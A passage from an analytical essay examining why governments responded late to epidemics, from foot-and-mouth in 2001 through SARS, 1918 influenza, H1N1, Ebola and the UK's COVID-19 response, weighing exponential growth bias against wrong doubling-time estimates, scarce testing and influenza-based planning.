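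Officials underestimated the starting number, N. On 20 February, they knew of an infected abattoir and an infected farm next door, but not that at least 57 farms already had the virus, or that sheep sold at Longtown market in Cumbria were carrying it across the country. According to the National Audit Office, they believed that local restrictions would be enough and that they lacked the evidence to justify a national ban, which had no precedent. Misjudging exponential growth had little to do with the delay, and nobody had yet seen enough cases to calculate a growth rate.

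The *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001 Inquiry Report* accepts that a national ban would probably have looked disproportionate, but concludes that it would have been justified. Anyone could have worked out on the evening of 20 February that the sick pigs had come from somewhere and that an unidentified farm was still spreading the virus. The Netherlands began restricting its own livestock on 21 February because of the news from Essex. The disease still reached the country a month later, probably in calves that had been near infected British sheep at a stop in France.

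The British plan was also too small for the outbreak. Following European guidance, it assumed no more than 10 infected premises at a time, but 57 farms were already infected when the outbreak was noticed. The State Veterinary Service had needed about 80% of its vets for a swine fever outbreak with just 16 cases in 2000. According to the inquiry, foot-and-mouth used up vets quickly because each infected farm needed a vet and two helpers, who then had to stay away from other farms for a time, and each led to further farms that needed checking. Vets became too scarce to slaughter infected herds promptly, and the remaining animals went on infecting others. A ban on 20 February would have made the epidemic smaller, but the number of infected farms would still have exceeded the plan's limit.

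Exponential growth bias may have played a larger part in the following weeks. The veterinary service told ministers that it was only a matter of time before its policy worked. In mid-March, scientific advisers warned that new cases could grow exponentially while vets were still trying to catch up with the disease. The government did not open its emergency briefing room until day 31. Yet on the first weekend, the service's head of personnel had foreseen an "exponential" rise in demand for staff. At least one manager had therefore judged the growth correctly, and the inquiry blamed culture and communication for the failure to pass such warnings upwards. It found that the service valued its independence, disliked admitting that it was not coping, and had few outsiders checking its claims.

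One fast response to the same epidemic went badly. From 27 February the government let local authorities close footpaths, including those far from any infected farm, without explicit scientific advice that walkers were a serious risk. Farmers' leaders and members of all parties had demanded the closures. Tourism and related businesses lost between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion, compared with £0.6 billion for farming and the food chain, though media images of burning carcasses also kept visitors away. The National Trust, a large landowner that had at first supported the closures, later called them the most costly decision of the outbreak. Nobody had planned how to reopen the paths, and some stayed shut until July.

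The ban on moving animals and the closure of footpaths were both precautions taken on little evidence. Moving infected animals was the quickest way to spread the virus, so a few days' ban had a large benefit. The footpath closures had a small and uncertain benefit, and their cost rose every week. Hansard (2002) records that by November 2002 the government had committed itself to a national movement ban as soon as a first case was confirmed, so officials would not have to debate whether a ban was proportionate on the day they had the least time. The inquiry had also proposed teams that would respond to every suspected case, so that false alarms would serve as practice. This keeps C low, unlike vaccinating a whole country.

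### SARS in 2003

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, was contained despite a late response. The first known patients fell ill in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, and the WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March. By then travellers had carried the virus to Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. By July health workers had broken every known chain of transmission. About 8,100 people had caught the disease and nearly 800 had died.

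The delay in responding to SARS came from officials who held back information about the outbreak in Guangdong. Foreign governments had no reliable figures for its growth, so they could not have underestimated it. The late response still worked because people with SARS passed on little infection before they had symptoms and were most infectious in about the second week of illness, when many were already in hospital. Isolating patients when they became ill could therefore prevent most transmission.

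Suppose that R is 3, roughly its value for SARS before control measures. To make the outbreak shrink, a response has to prevent more than two-thirds of all transmission. If 10% of transmission happens before symptoms, isolation has to prevent about 74% of the rest, which is difficult but possible. If half happens before symptoms, even perfect isolation as soon as symptoms start leaves R at 1.5, so the outbreak would keep growing if the response relied only on isolating the sick, however early it began.

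The uneven spread of SARS helped too, because it let more chains of infection die out by chance. Transmission also happened mostly in hospitals, where staff could change their procedures.

It is harder to tell how much isolation contributed. Hong Kong also closed schools and swimming pools, cancelled sports events and disinfected taxis, and many people wore masks and avoided one another. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures* notes that other respiratory infections apparently declined there during the epidemic. Isolating SARS patients would not have caused that decline, so the general reduction in contacts probably slowed SARS too. Whichever measures contained SARS, their success four months after it began is weak evidence that a similar delay would be safe with influenza, which spreads faster and partly before people feel ill.

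### American cities in 1918, compared in 2007

Before 2007, few health officials thought that closing schools and banning gatherings would do much against pandemic influenza. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures* reviews reports from 1918 and finds little sign of success. Lomé, in Togo, isolated patients and their contacts, halted traffic and shut schools and churches, but influenza was well established there by October. Edmonton, in Canada, took similar measures with no obvious effect. According to the review, nobody seemed to have tested whether such measures were partly effective.

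Three studies published in 2007 compared American cities that had reacted to the 1918 influenza virus at different times. Hatchett and colleagues looked at 17 cities and found that those that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about 50% lower than the others. The difference in total deaths was only about 20%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

Their best-known comparison is between Philadelphia and St Louis. Philadelphia reported its first civilian cases on 17 September 1918, held a large parade on 28 September and closed schools and other gathering places on 3 October. St Louis reported its first civilian cases on 5 October and introduced similar measures two days later. Philadelphia therefore took 14 days longer to act after its first reported cases. In its worst week, it had 257 more deaths from influenza and pneumonia per 100,000 people than normal, compared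 with 31 in St Louis. By the end of December, these excess deaths totalled 719 per 100,000 in Philadelphia and 347 in St Louis.

Hatchett and colleagues estimated that 14 days was three to five doubling times for influenza, long enough for infections to multiply by 8 to 32. Philadelphia's worst week was about 8 times as deadly as St Louis's, but its total deaths were only about twice as high. Delay can multiply infections by the time a response begins without multiplying the final toll by the same amount. Philadelphia's epidemic slowed as it ran out of people to infect, while many people in St Louis could still catch the disease later.

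Most cities kept their measures for only 2 to 8 weeks, according to *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*. Those that relaxed earlier had second waves, which tended to be larger where the first had been small. An early response therefore lowered the peak, but its effect on the total toll depended on how long the city could maintain it. A lower peak still helps when hospitals are full. Postponing infections also saves lives if a vaccine or better treatment arrives in time, but there was no effective vaccine in 1918.

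Bootsma and Ferguson fitted an epidemic model to the death records. They estimated that the measures cut deaths by 10 to 30%, as *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* reports, and that timing strongly influenced the size of the autumn wave. An effect of that size helps explain the older pessimism, because doctors in a city where deaths fell by a fifth would still have seen a catastrophe and could not have observed how many people would have died without the measures.

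In *The influenza of 1918*, Markel and colleagues had the largest sample, following 43 cities from 8 September 1918 to 22 February 1919. They recorded when each city isolated the sick, quarantined their contacts, closed schools and banned gatherings. Cities that acted earlier had later and lower peaks and fewer deaths overall. The rank correlation between a slower response and higher total mortality was 0.37, so the order in which cities acted accounts for roughly a seventh (0.37² ≈ 0.14) of the variation in how they ranked for deaths.

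With only 43 cities, it is hard to separate the effect of early action from the effects of other differences between them. Influenza generally reached the eastern ports first, so people in cities further inland could read about Boston and Philadelphia for weeks before their own outbreaks. Officials there had more time to prepare, but residents could also start avoiding crowds without an order, and the virus may have changed as it spread. The cities also differed in poverty, crowding and earlier exposure. Most introduced several measures within days of one another, so it is almost impossible to separate the effect of school closures from that of bans on gatherings.

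In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, the historian John Barry (2007) challenged the account of what two of the largest cities had done. Correcting the records for two cities would probably not remove a correlation across 43, but a newspaper announcement is a poor measure of what people did, and the same problem could affect other cities in the sample.

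Even so, the three studies used different methods and found effects in the same direction. The difference in peaks is also so large that only severe confounding could explain all of it. The estimates for total deaths are less reliable, and none of the three studies supports a precise estimate of the harm from one week of delay.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

This new confidence in early action was first tested in the spring of 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico. The WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April and a pandemic on 11 June, and governments ordered large amounts of vaccine. The virus spread around the world but killed far fewer people than the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, according to The New Atlantis' *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* (2011).

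Critics soon called the response excessive. In an article quoted by Inside Story, two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed the WHO's rigid attachment to its existing plans. They argued that the WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic shortly before the outbreak, dropping the requirement that a virus be completely new and cause widespread, severe disease. On their account, the 2009 outbreak met the new definition but not the old one.

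The criticism is right that reasoning from growth alone leaves a gap, because the delay factor measures growth in cases and the harm also depends on how severe each case is. In April 2009 officials could see that the virus was spreading quickly, but they couldn't yet know how often it killed. Severe cases reach hospitals and mild ones go uncounted, so early estimates of severity tend to be too high. A forecaster with no exponential growth bias would have had the same problem.

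How excessive the response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic was depends on whether one counts deaths or years of life lost. *Reflections on pandemic H1N1 2009 and the international response* (2010) puts the lower end of the mortality estimates at about the number of deaths in a typical seasonal H3N2 epidemic. But the victims in 2009 were younger, and a healthy young person who dies loses more years of life than someone old and chronically ill, so the pandemic was worse by that measure than by the number of deaths.

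National authorities then nominated experts for an international review under the WHO, and Fineberg, who had examined the 1976 programme, was elected chair. The 1976 virus failed to spread, so a rule requiring a second outbreak before mass vaccination would have prevented that programme. The 2009 virus spread everywhere and would have met the same condition within weeks. A rule for 2009 would have needed a second condition, on severity, but the virus would have kept multiplying while authorities waited for that evidence.

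### Ebola in West Africa, 2014 to 2015

Ebola kills a large share of the people it infects, so its severity was never in doubt in 2014. The WHO publicly reported an outbreak in Guinea on 23 March and declared an international emergency on 8 August, about four and a half months later. By then, reported cases had risen from fewer than 100 to about 1,800, and the outbreak had spread from Guinea to Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria.

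That is an average of one doubling a month, but the growth was uneven. Cases seemed to be subsiding in Guinea in the spring, before the virus took hold in the capitals of Liberia and Sierra Leone. Anyone projecting from the April figures would have expected little trouble, whether they used a straight line or a correctly fitted exponential curve. The slow start and missed cases probably misled officials more than any failure to understand compounding. Governments also worried about trade and travel, and the WHO was careful about declaring emergencies after its experience of 2009.

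Growth was faster by late summer. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the American CDC's own role, describes a model the agency built in which peak cases roughly tripled for each month that a larger response was delayed. Tripling in 30 days means a doubling time of 19 days and a delay factor of about 1.3 for one week. A week's delay was much less harmful than it had been for British livestock, but the world had delayed for months.

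Adam Kucharski and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine reached a similar conclusion in a retrospective analysis of Sierra Leone. They estimated that additional treatment beds, which took infectious people out of their homes, had prevented about 56,600 infections by early February 2015, and that opening the beds one month earlier would have prevented a further 12,500. Both figures include unreported cases and depend on the model's estimate of how the epidemic would have grown without the beds.

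Forecasts of Ebola cases made in the autumn of 2014 were far higher than the eventual total. In September the CDC projected that, without further action or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for undercounting. The whole epidemic produced about 28,600 reported cases, about one-nineteenth of the lower figure.

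The projection was conditional, so the outcome doesn't by itself prove it wrong. *Ebola in West Africa* credits its worst-case scenarios with helping to set off a massive global response, which would mean the forecast helped to prevent what it described. That is probably partly true, although the agency is judging its own work. But most of the treatment units that the American military built in Liberia opened after cases there had peaked, so those units can't explain why cases began to fall. By November, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014) were pointing out in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* that models differed on whether Liberia's epidemic was slowing.

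The forecast was especially sensitive to changes in transmission because R was low. According to *Understanding Ebola*, three estimates for Liberia lay between 1.36 and 1.83, and those for Sierra Leone ranged from 1.4 to 2.53. The United Nations put R at about 1.4 for the whole epidemic in September and below 1 in December. At an R of 1.4, preventing 29% of transmission is enough to stop growth, compared with 67% at an R of 3. Safer burials and fewer visits to the sick could achieve much of that reduction before many new beds opened. A four-month projection with a fixed doubling time could not account for such changes.

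The model gave good support for the claim that a month's delay would make matters considerably worse while the outbreak was growing at its August rate, but poor support for its projected total. Officials deciding in September could see the danger of delay without knowing whether January would bring 30,000 cases or 500,000. But newspapers reported the enormous total, and its failure to materialise gave later sceptics of epidemic modelling an easy example.

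Nigeria had meanwhile stopped its outbreak with a response that began within days. A traveller from Liberia brought the virus to Lagos, a city of well over 10 million people, on 20 July 2014. *Characterizing the dynamics underlying global spread of epidemics* mentions some evidence that the traveller already had symptoms when boarding the plane. Staff at a Lagos hospital suspected Ebola and kept the patient there, and health workers began looking for everyone who might have caught it. They took over staff and an emergency centre from Nigeria's campaign against polio. The outbreak ended after 20 cases and 8 deaths, and the WHO declared the country free of Ebola on 20 October.

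Health workers followed nearly 900 contacts of 20 cases, about 45 for each case. A well-organised team could handle that many cases spread over several weeks. At the same ratio, 1,000 cases would have meant 45,000 contacts, more than any team in the region could have visited every day. By August, Liberia had too many cases for contact tracing to keep up.

Nigeria had advantages besides speed. Its outbreak began with a single known introduction, a traveller who arrived by air and went straight to a hospital. If he had gone to a family home in a crowded district, the same team would have started later, with more cases and no list of contacts. Guinea's outbreak had begun in a remote forest region months before anyone identified the virus, and Liberia and Sierra Leone had few doctors after years of civil war.

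## January to March 2020: why governments acted late against COVID-19

The first warning of COVID-19 came early, whereas Ebola had spread in Guinea for months before anyone identified it. Health authorities in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. The British government ordered people to stay at home 12 weeks later, on 23 March 2020. Its scientific advisers kept minutes of their meetings during those weeks, and a public inquiry has since published many of the papers that ministers read. We therefore know how fast British officials thought the disease was growing.

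### From the first advisers' meeting to the lockdown

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of experts that the British government convenes in a crisis, first discussed the virus on 22 January. According to the minutes, *Precautionary SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (WN-CoV)* (2020), Wuhan could not keep up with the demand for tests and almost certainly had many more cases than China had reported. SAGE thought the data too poor for a reliable worst-case estimate. Its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, first met on 27 January (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*, 2021).

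On 24 January the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the first meeting on the virus of COBR, the committee for national emergencies. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, then said the risk to the public was low and the country was well prepared, according to the Health Foundation's *Government holds first COBR meeting on 2019-nCoV* (2020). Four days later SAGE agreed to base its worst case on existing plans for an influenza pandemic. SAGE also endorsed two triggers for a change of approach, sustained spread between people outside China or a severe case in the UK, according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, and the UK confirmed its first two cases the next day.

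Little changed in February. On 11 February SAGE advised the government to continue planning for something like influenza (*Sixth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)*, 2020). To predict when a British epidemic would peak, SAGE assumed that cases would double about as fast as in Wuhan. The Doctor reports that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair COBR until 2 March. By then the UK had 40 confirmed cases, and SPI-M-O, in its *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), judged sustained transmission in the country likely.

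On 10 March SAGE thought the UK had as many as 5,000 to 10,000 cases. *SAGE 14 minutes* (2020) put the country four to five weeks behind Italy and, without new measures, 10 to 14 weeks from its peak. SAGE suggested that people with symptoms should start isolating once about 100 patients had needed intensive care, which it expected within 10 days. One to three weeks later, when the total was between 100 and 300, whole households would isolate and people over 70 would reduce their contacts. If intensive care cases double every 3 days, they rise from 100 to 300 in less than 5 days.

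This timetable lasted less than a week. On 13 March SAGE learned that its data were 5 to 7 days old and concluded that there were probably more cases than it had thought. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) records that it still expected "broadly the same epidemic trajectory and time to peak". Community testing ended that day to keep tests for hospitals and health workers. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes how Johnson, his chief adviser Dominic Cummings and a few others worked on a new strategy in Downing Street over the following weekend.

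On 10 March SAGE estimated that the UK had 5,000 to 10,000 cases in total. By 16 March it thought the UK might have that many new cases every day. It also had clear figures for intensive care capacity, and it now advised more social distancing as soon as possible, according to *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020). Johnson announced voluntary restrictions the same day. On 18 March SAGE supported closing schools, pubs and restaurants closed on 20 March, and Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March.

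The UK then had 6,650 confirmed cases and 335 deaths. Italy had ordered a national lockdown exactly two weeks earlier, with 7,375 cases and 366 deaths. Britain had been able to watch Italy's outbreak during that time, but its own reached almost the same point before it locked down.

### The official doubling times

On 16 March, SAGE put the doubling time at 5 to 6 days. Two days later, *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020) still described 5 to 7 days as a reasonable assumption. The estimate began to fall on 20 March, when SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) estimated that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every 3 to 5 days. *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) narrowed this to 3 to 4 days on 23 March, the day of the lockdown. Pellis and colleagues found that European outbreaks had doubled about every 3 days on average before governments took strong measures, with estimates for individual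 countries ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 14 days | Time for 100 intensive care patients to become 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, 16 March | 5 to 6 days | 5- to 7-fold | 15 to 18 days |
| SAGE, 18 March | 5 to 7 days | 4- to 7-fold | 15 to 21 days |
| SPI-M-O, 20 March (intensive care) | 3 to 5 days | 7- to 25-fold | 9 to 15 days |
| SAGE, 23 March (intensive care) | 3 to 4 days | 11- to 25-fold | 9 to 12 days |
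| Pellis and colleagues (European average) | about 3 days | 25-fold | 9 days |

Cases grow about 6-fold in two weeks if they double every 5.5 days, the middle of SAGE's range on 16 March, and 25-fold if they double every 3 days.

The slower figure came mostly from early studies of Wuhan based on few cases and uncertain reports. Those studies appeared first and in prominent journals, so later papers kept citing them. Pellis and colleagues point out that some estimates from China, including one from January 2020, were much faster but got less attention.

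British case counts also suggested faster growth. Confirmed cases rose from 40 on 2 March to 456 on 11 March, doubling every 2.6 days, and then to 1,950 on 17 March, doubling every 2.9 days. But confirmed cases also rise when laboratories do more tests, so SAGE had some reason to distrust the count. The statistician Sheila Bird, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to increase in UK case numbers of COVID-19 to 590* (2020), noticed that total cases had at first doubled every two days but were now growing only 1.6-fold in that time. She suggested that the public might have responded well to official advice, but cases growing at that rate still double about every three days.

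More careful methods did not necessarily give better estimates. *Nowcasting ICU Demand in England* (2020), from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, used British case records up to 17 March but treated the last 14 days as unreliable because of reporting delays. That left only people who had fallen ill by about 3 March. The paper estimated a doubling time of 7 days, with an uncertainty range of 3.8 to 41.4 days. Over two weeks, that range corresponds to between 1.3-fold and 13-fold growth, which still excludes the 25-fold growth that a doubling time of 3 days produces.

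SPI-M-O changed its estimate of the doubling time after seeing two independent analyses on 20 March. One came from the public health agency's modellers and the other from Pellis and colleagues, who compared several European countries and checked the case counts against Italian hospital data. Hospital admissions depend less than case counts on how many tests a country does, so the estimate of faster growth was hard to dismiss. *UK predictions for SAGE* contrasts a doubling time of under 3 days with the 5.5 to 6 days that Imperial College London had assumed in Report 9, its influential forecast of the epidemic.

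At SPI-M-O's meeting on 23 March, Pellis and colleagues said that a new measure would have no visible effect in the data for at least 9 days. On 13 March, the government had told people with symptoms to stay at home, and daily confirmed cases kept doubling about every 3 days for the next 9 days, rising roughly eightfold. If the government had waited to see whether closing pubs was working, it would not have known until about 29 March.

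The new estimate took time to spread through government. A dashboard published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, showing the 6,650 cases confirmed by the day of the lockdown, still gives a doubling time of 5 to 7 days and marks it as accurate on 18 March. On 27 March the minister Michael Gove announced that cases were doubling every three to four days, which surprised the journalist Robert Peston. The government's forecasts had started from a figure of five days, according to Peston (2020), in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*

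### A wrong rate and a wrong calculation

A person with exponential growth bias can know that cases double every 3 days and still greatly underestimate how many there will be in two weeks. Using the wrong doubling time is a different mistake, which people can make even if they calculate exponential growth correctly.

The two errors can produce almost the same forecast. Suppose there are 100 cases and the number doubles every 3 days. An official who knows the doubling time but projects a straight line adds 100 cases every 3 days and expects 567 after two weeks, while one who compounds correctly but assumes a doubling time of 5.5 days expects 584. The true number is about 2,540. Identifying which mistake a forecaster made therefore requires a record of the calculation, because either one can lead to a low forecast and a late decision.

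On 18 March, in a paper called "Protecting London", Whitty warned Johnson that the capital's normal intensive care capacity would run out in 15 days. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published the reasoning. London had 800 intensive care beds, COVID-19 patients occupied more than 100 of them, and numbers were doubling every 5 to 6 days. Going from 100 to 800 takes three doublings, so 15 days is correct for a doubling time of 5 days. A straight-line projection from the same figures would have given 35 days. The advisers compounded correctly but used the wrong growth rate, because with a doubling time of 3 days, London had 9 days.

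The wrong growth rate only partly explains what happened in the following days. Whitty also told Johnson in his paper that SAGE would need two to three weeks to understand the effect of the measures of 16 March. Even with the slower doubling time of 5 days, London could have run out of beds before then, so correct compounding at that rate was enough to show that waiting for evidence was unsafe. On 18 March SAGE warned that reliable data would come too late to guide decisions on further measures, and that if such measures were necessary, it would be better to take them early.

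The bias could still have affected people who read these papers. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, who all contributed to SPI-M-O, call exponential growth counterintuitive and give an example from the debate about relaxing restrictions at Christmas 2020. Infections grow or shrink at a rate proportional to R − 1. If R is 2 without restrictions and 0.8 in lockdown, infections grow five times as fast without restrictions as they shrink in lockdown, so each day of relaxation takes five days of lockdown to undo. But ministers were at least hearing about growth in terms of doubling, since Johnson told the public on 16 March 2020 that cases could double every 5 or 6 days without drastic action. Nobody asked ministers to write down how many cases they expected, so there is no direct measure of their bias.

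### When the advisers knew

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, remembered these events differently. He told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that SAGE had changed its advice in mid-March because modellers saw that the epidemic was doubling every three days instead of every six or seven. In later evidence to the Inquiry, he said that new information on 13 March showed the epidemic was larger and growing faster than expected.

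The climate scientist James Annan wrote to the Inquiry that this testimony conflicted with the minutes. SAGE was still using a doubling time of 5 to 6 days on 16 March, and Vallance gave a figure of about five days at a press conference that day. The first official paper to mention a doubling time as short as three days dates from 20 March. Annan suggested that Vallance had confused the weekend of 14 March with the following weekend.

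If SAGE knew on 16 March that cases were doubling every three days, ministers waited a week after receiving very alarming advice before locking down. If it learned this on 20 March, ministers locked down three days later, and the scientists account for more of the delay.

Annan is right about the doubling time. Faster estimates were circulating. Neil Ferguson, a modeller on SAGE, told Peston on 17 March that the new baseline was 4.3 days, but SAGE did not adopt even that figure the next day. Vallance's recollection is more accurate about the size of the epidemic, because SAGE recognised on 13 March that it had undercounted. Another version of that day's minutes, *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), is firmer than the one on the government's website. It states that the UK is definitely further ahead on the epidemic curve, where the website version has "may", and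 it calls for household isolation "as soon as practical" instead of "soon".

Annan also argued that SAGE was not pressing for much stricter action than the government was taking. This is mostly right, though on 16 March SAGE wanted more distancing as soon as possible. Johnson announced such measures within hours, and SAGE did not recommend on 16 or 18 March that people be legally ordered to stay at home. SAGE attributed its change of advice to accumulating data, including data on intensive care capacity, and did not change its estimate of the growth rate.

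### Scarce tests and influenza plans

Baroness Hallett, the judge who chairs the Inquiry, called the British response "too little, too late" in November 2025. Her *Module 2 Report* describes February 2020 as a "lost month" and finds that all four UK governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat. It also cites modelling, disputed in its details, suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. Its findings on the causes of the delay include several alternatives to exponential growth bias.

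Scarce tests are the best explanation for why officials misjudged the size of the epidemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that limited testing and weak surveillance hid how far the virus had spread. On 18 March the country could do only about 6,000 tests a day. Even the figures for intensive care were uncertain. SAGE had a count of 62 intensive care patients in London when Whitty's paper put the number of occupied beds above 100.

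Underestimating the growth rate made the delay in case data more harmful. Data that are 5 to 7 days old show about half the current number of cases if cases double every 5.5 days, but only a fifth to a third if they double every 3 days. An adviser who assumed the slower rate when the faster one was true would have underestimated current cases even after correcting for the delay.

The shortage of tests was partly a result of earlier inaction. SAGE had known since 22 January that official counts were missing many cases. The governments also learned early on that their system for testing and tracing contacts was inadequate for a pandemic, and Hallett criticises them for failing to improve it. Poor data can explain why a minister did not know how many people were infected on 10 March, but not why the minister had not spent February trying to find out.

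The influenza plans had a larger effect on what the advisers recommended. These plans were based on the assumption that a government could slow a pandemic virus but not stop it, so the aim was to spread infections out enough for hospitals to cope. Given that aim, a very early lockdown looks like a mistake, because most people can still catch the virus when it ends. In 1918, American cities with small first waves tended to have larger second ones. On 13 March, SAGE agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak. Government scientists had earlier advised waiting until the epidemic was nearer its peak before imposing restrictions, partly to build population immunity, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

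A forecaster with no exponential growth bias would also have waited under this plan. The plan was weak because it needed precise timing, and the detection lag meant officials would have been relying on figures that were already eight times too low. Vallance later told the Inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions so precisely, the BBC reports. In a 2021 report quoted by Courthouse News, MPs were surprised that nobody had challenged the "fatalistic assumptions" about suppressing the virus before hospitals were clearly in danger.

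The plan and the wrong growth rate also reinforced each other. Officials who believed the peak was 10 to 14 weeks away could reasonably save their strongest measures for later. With a doubling time of 3 days, the peak would have come much sooner, leaving far less time to prepare.

### Fatigue, cost and reluctance to go first

Some advisers worried that people would tire of restrictions and stop following them just when they mattered most. On 10 March SAGE wanted a balance between measures with a large effect in theory and measures that people could keep up for long periods. Three days later it judged the evidence on fatigue weak and advised that difficulty in maintaining behaviour "should not be taken as a reason to delay". On 16 March it agreed not to base its advice on limited evidence about compliance. Fear of fatigue may have affected planning in February and early March, but it can't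 explain much of the delay in the last ten days.

The harm a lockdown would do was a more serious reason to hesitate, because it would close businesses and schools and confine millions of people who were not ill. But Hallett found that no government had planned for a lockdown or properly examined what one would do to schools, jobs and vulnerable people. The BBC also reports that there was no formal way to assess harms to mental health or education. Ministers may well have feared these harms, but they had no estimate of them to compare with the harm from waiting. If they had weighed the two and decided to wait, the delay would have been a judgement about harms rather than a misunderstanding of growth. Without an estimate, it was easy to put off the decision until hospitals were about to fill.

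Officials were also reluctant to act before other countries did. By 12 March, containment through tracing and isolation had failed in the UK, yet Whitty "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment", according to the Inquiry's report as quoted by the BBC. He preferred to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry judged this wrong because the virus was already spreading widely.

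Ministers in turn waited for the scientists. Cummings and Hancock told MPs that they had been reluctant to challenge scientific advice, according to Medical Xpress (2021). Cummings has since blamed the experts for advising the government "to do almost nothing" and accused the Inquiry of rewriting history to protect them. He has an interest in this version because the Inquiry's report criticises him too, but the minutes support part of his complaint, since SAGE recommended no urgent nationwide restrictions until mid-March. The report also has a section headed "Flawed scientific advice" (The Week, *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*), though Hallett also praises the quality of SAGE's work under pressure.

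Political leaders were also slow to take charge. Johnson did not chair COBR until more than five weeks after its first meeting on the virus, and the Inquiry found him too optimistic that it would come to nothing. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, ministers discussed COVID-19 only under "any other business" until late February. *Decision making in a crisis*, a report from the Institute for Government, a think tank, adds that it was unclear who in the British government was responsible for what. Hancock's department meanwhile kept assuring colleagues that the country was ready. Colleagues who believed this would have had little reason to hurry, even if they understood exponential growth well.

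### Governments that moved earlier

Many governments outside the UK also waited, so Johnson's habits and SAGE's minutes are unlikely to fully explain the delay. In May 2021, a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up, reached the same verdict on February 2020 as Hallett did four years later. It was "glaringly obvious to the Panel that February 2020 was a lost month", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*.

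The Panel mainly blamed a failure to understand the alarm. The declaration of 30 January was the strongest warning the WHO could give, but many governments took more notice on 11 March, when it used the word "pandemic". The Conversation explains that this word had no formal status in the international rules. According to D+C, the Panel found that most governments didn't understand the threat well enough or know how to respond, so they waited to see what would happen. This is consistent with exponential growth bias, because a few dozen cases look harmless to someone who expects linear growth, but it is equally consistent with officials having no plan for an illness of this kind.

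Like the UK, the United States had a problem with its data. It restricted travel from China at the start of February, but the CDC's first test kits were faulty, and federal rules made it hard for other laboratories to use their own. As a result, the country could detect little of its outbreak for most of that month. Authority was also divided between the federal government and the states. President Donald Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, but each state decided whether to order people to stay at home. California was the first to do so, on 19 March.

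Taiwan acted before anyone could have calculated a reliable growth rate. Its officials began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and opened a central command centre on 20 January, a day before confirming the island's first case, in a traveller returning from Wuhan. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS in 2003 and had afterwards built an organisation to respond to the next such disease, so a report of unexplained pneumonia in China was enough for officials to act, without a better forecast than Britain's. The early steps also cost little compared with a lockdown, and a false alarm would have done little harm.

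New Zealand's lockdown began on 25 March, two days after Johnson announced the British one. It counts as early because the country had only about 200 known cases and no deaths, compared with 6,650 cases in the UK, a difference of about five doublings, or 15 days if cases double every 3 days. New Zealand had also begun with a plan for influenza, but its government changed its aim from slowing the virus to eliminating it. Distance helped too, since fewer infected travellers had arrived and the country could close its borders. Its ministers may have had no better intuition for exponential growth than British ministers, but they faced the decision at an earlier stage of their outbreak, after watching what had happened in Italy.

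Acting at a low case count did not guarantee success. Pellis and colleagues mention India, which locked down on 24 March with 434 confirmed cases, and South Africa, which locked down on 27 March with 927. Neither had recorded a death in the figures available at the time, but both later had very large epidemics. Low counts can reflect a lack of tests, so both epidemics may have been further along than they appeared.

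According to The Conversation, the Panel considered effective high-level coordinating bodies critical to a country's ability to adapt as information changed. This fits Taiwan well. But the Panel compared 28 countries that differed in wealth, geography and luck, and governments with good institutions probably also had better tests and more public trust, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

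### The second wave

The autumn of 2020 is a better test of the explanations for the delay in March. By September the British government had far more COVID-19 tests, better data and recent experience of how quickly hospitals could fill. It no longer relied on the influenza plan. If bad data and a wrong estimate of the growth rate had been the only causes of the delay in March, the government should have responded promptly to the second wave.

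The UK government was late again in autumn 2020. The Inquiry found that ministers in England imposed weak restrictions despite warnings, while Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about tougher ones. A second national lockdown began on 5 November, but a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened it or possibly made it unnecessary. In Wales, the government introduced a two-week lockdown on 23 October, 18 days after advisers called for further restrictions. Hallett calls the repetition of the earlier mistakes "inexcusable".

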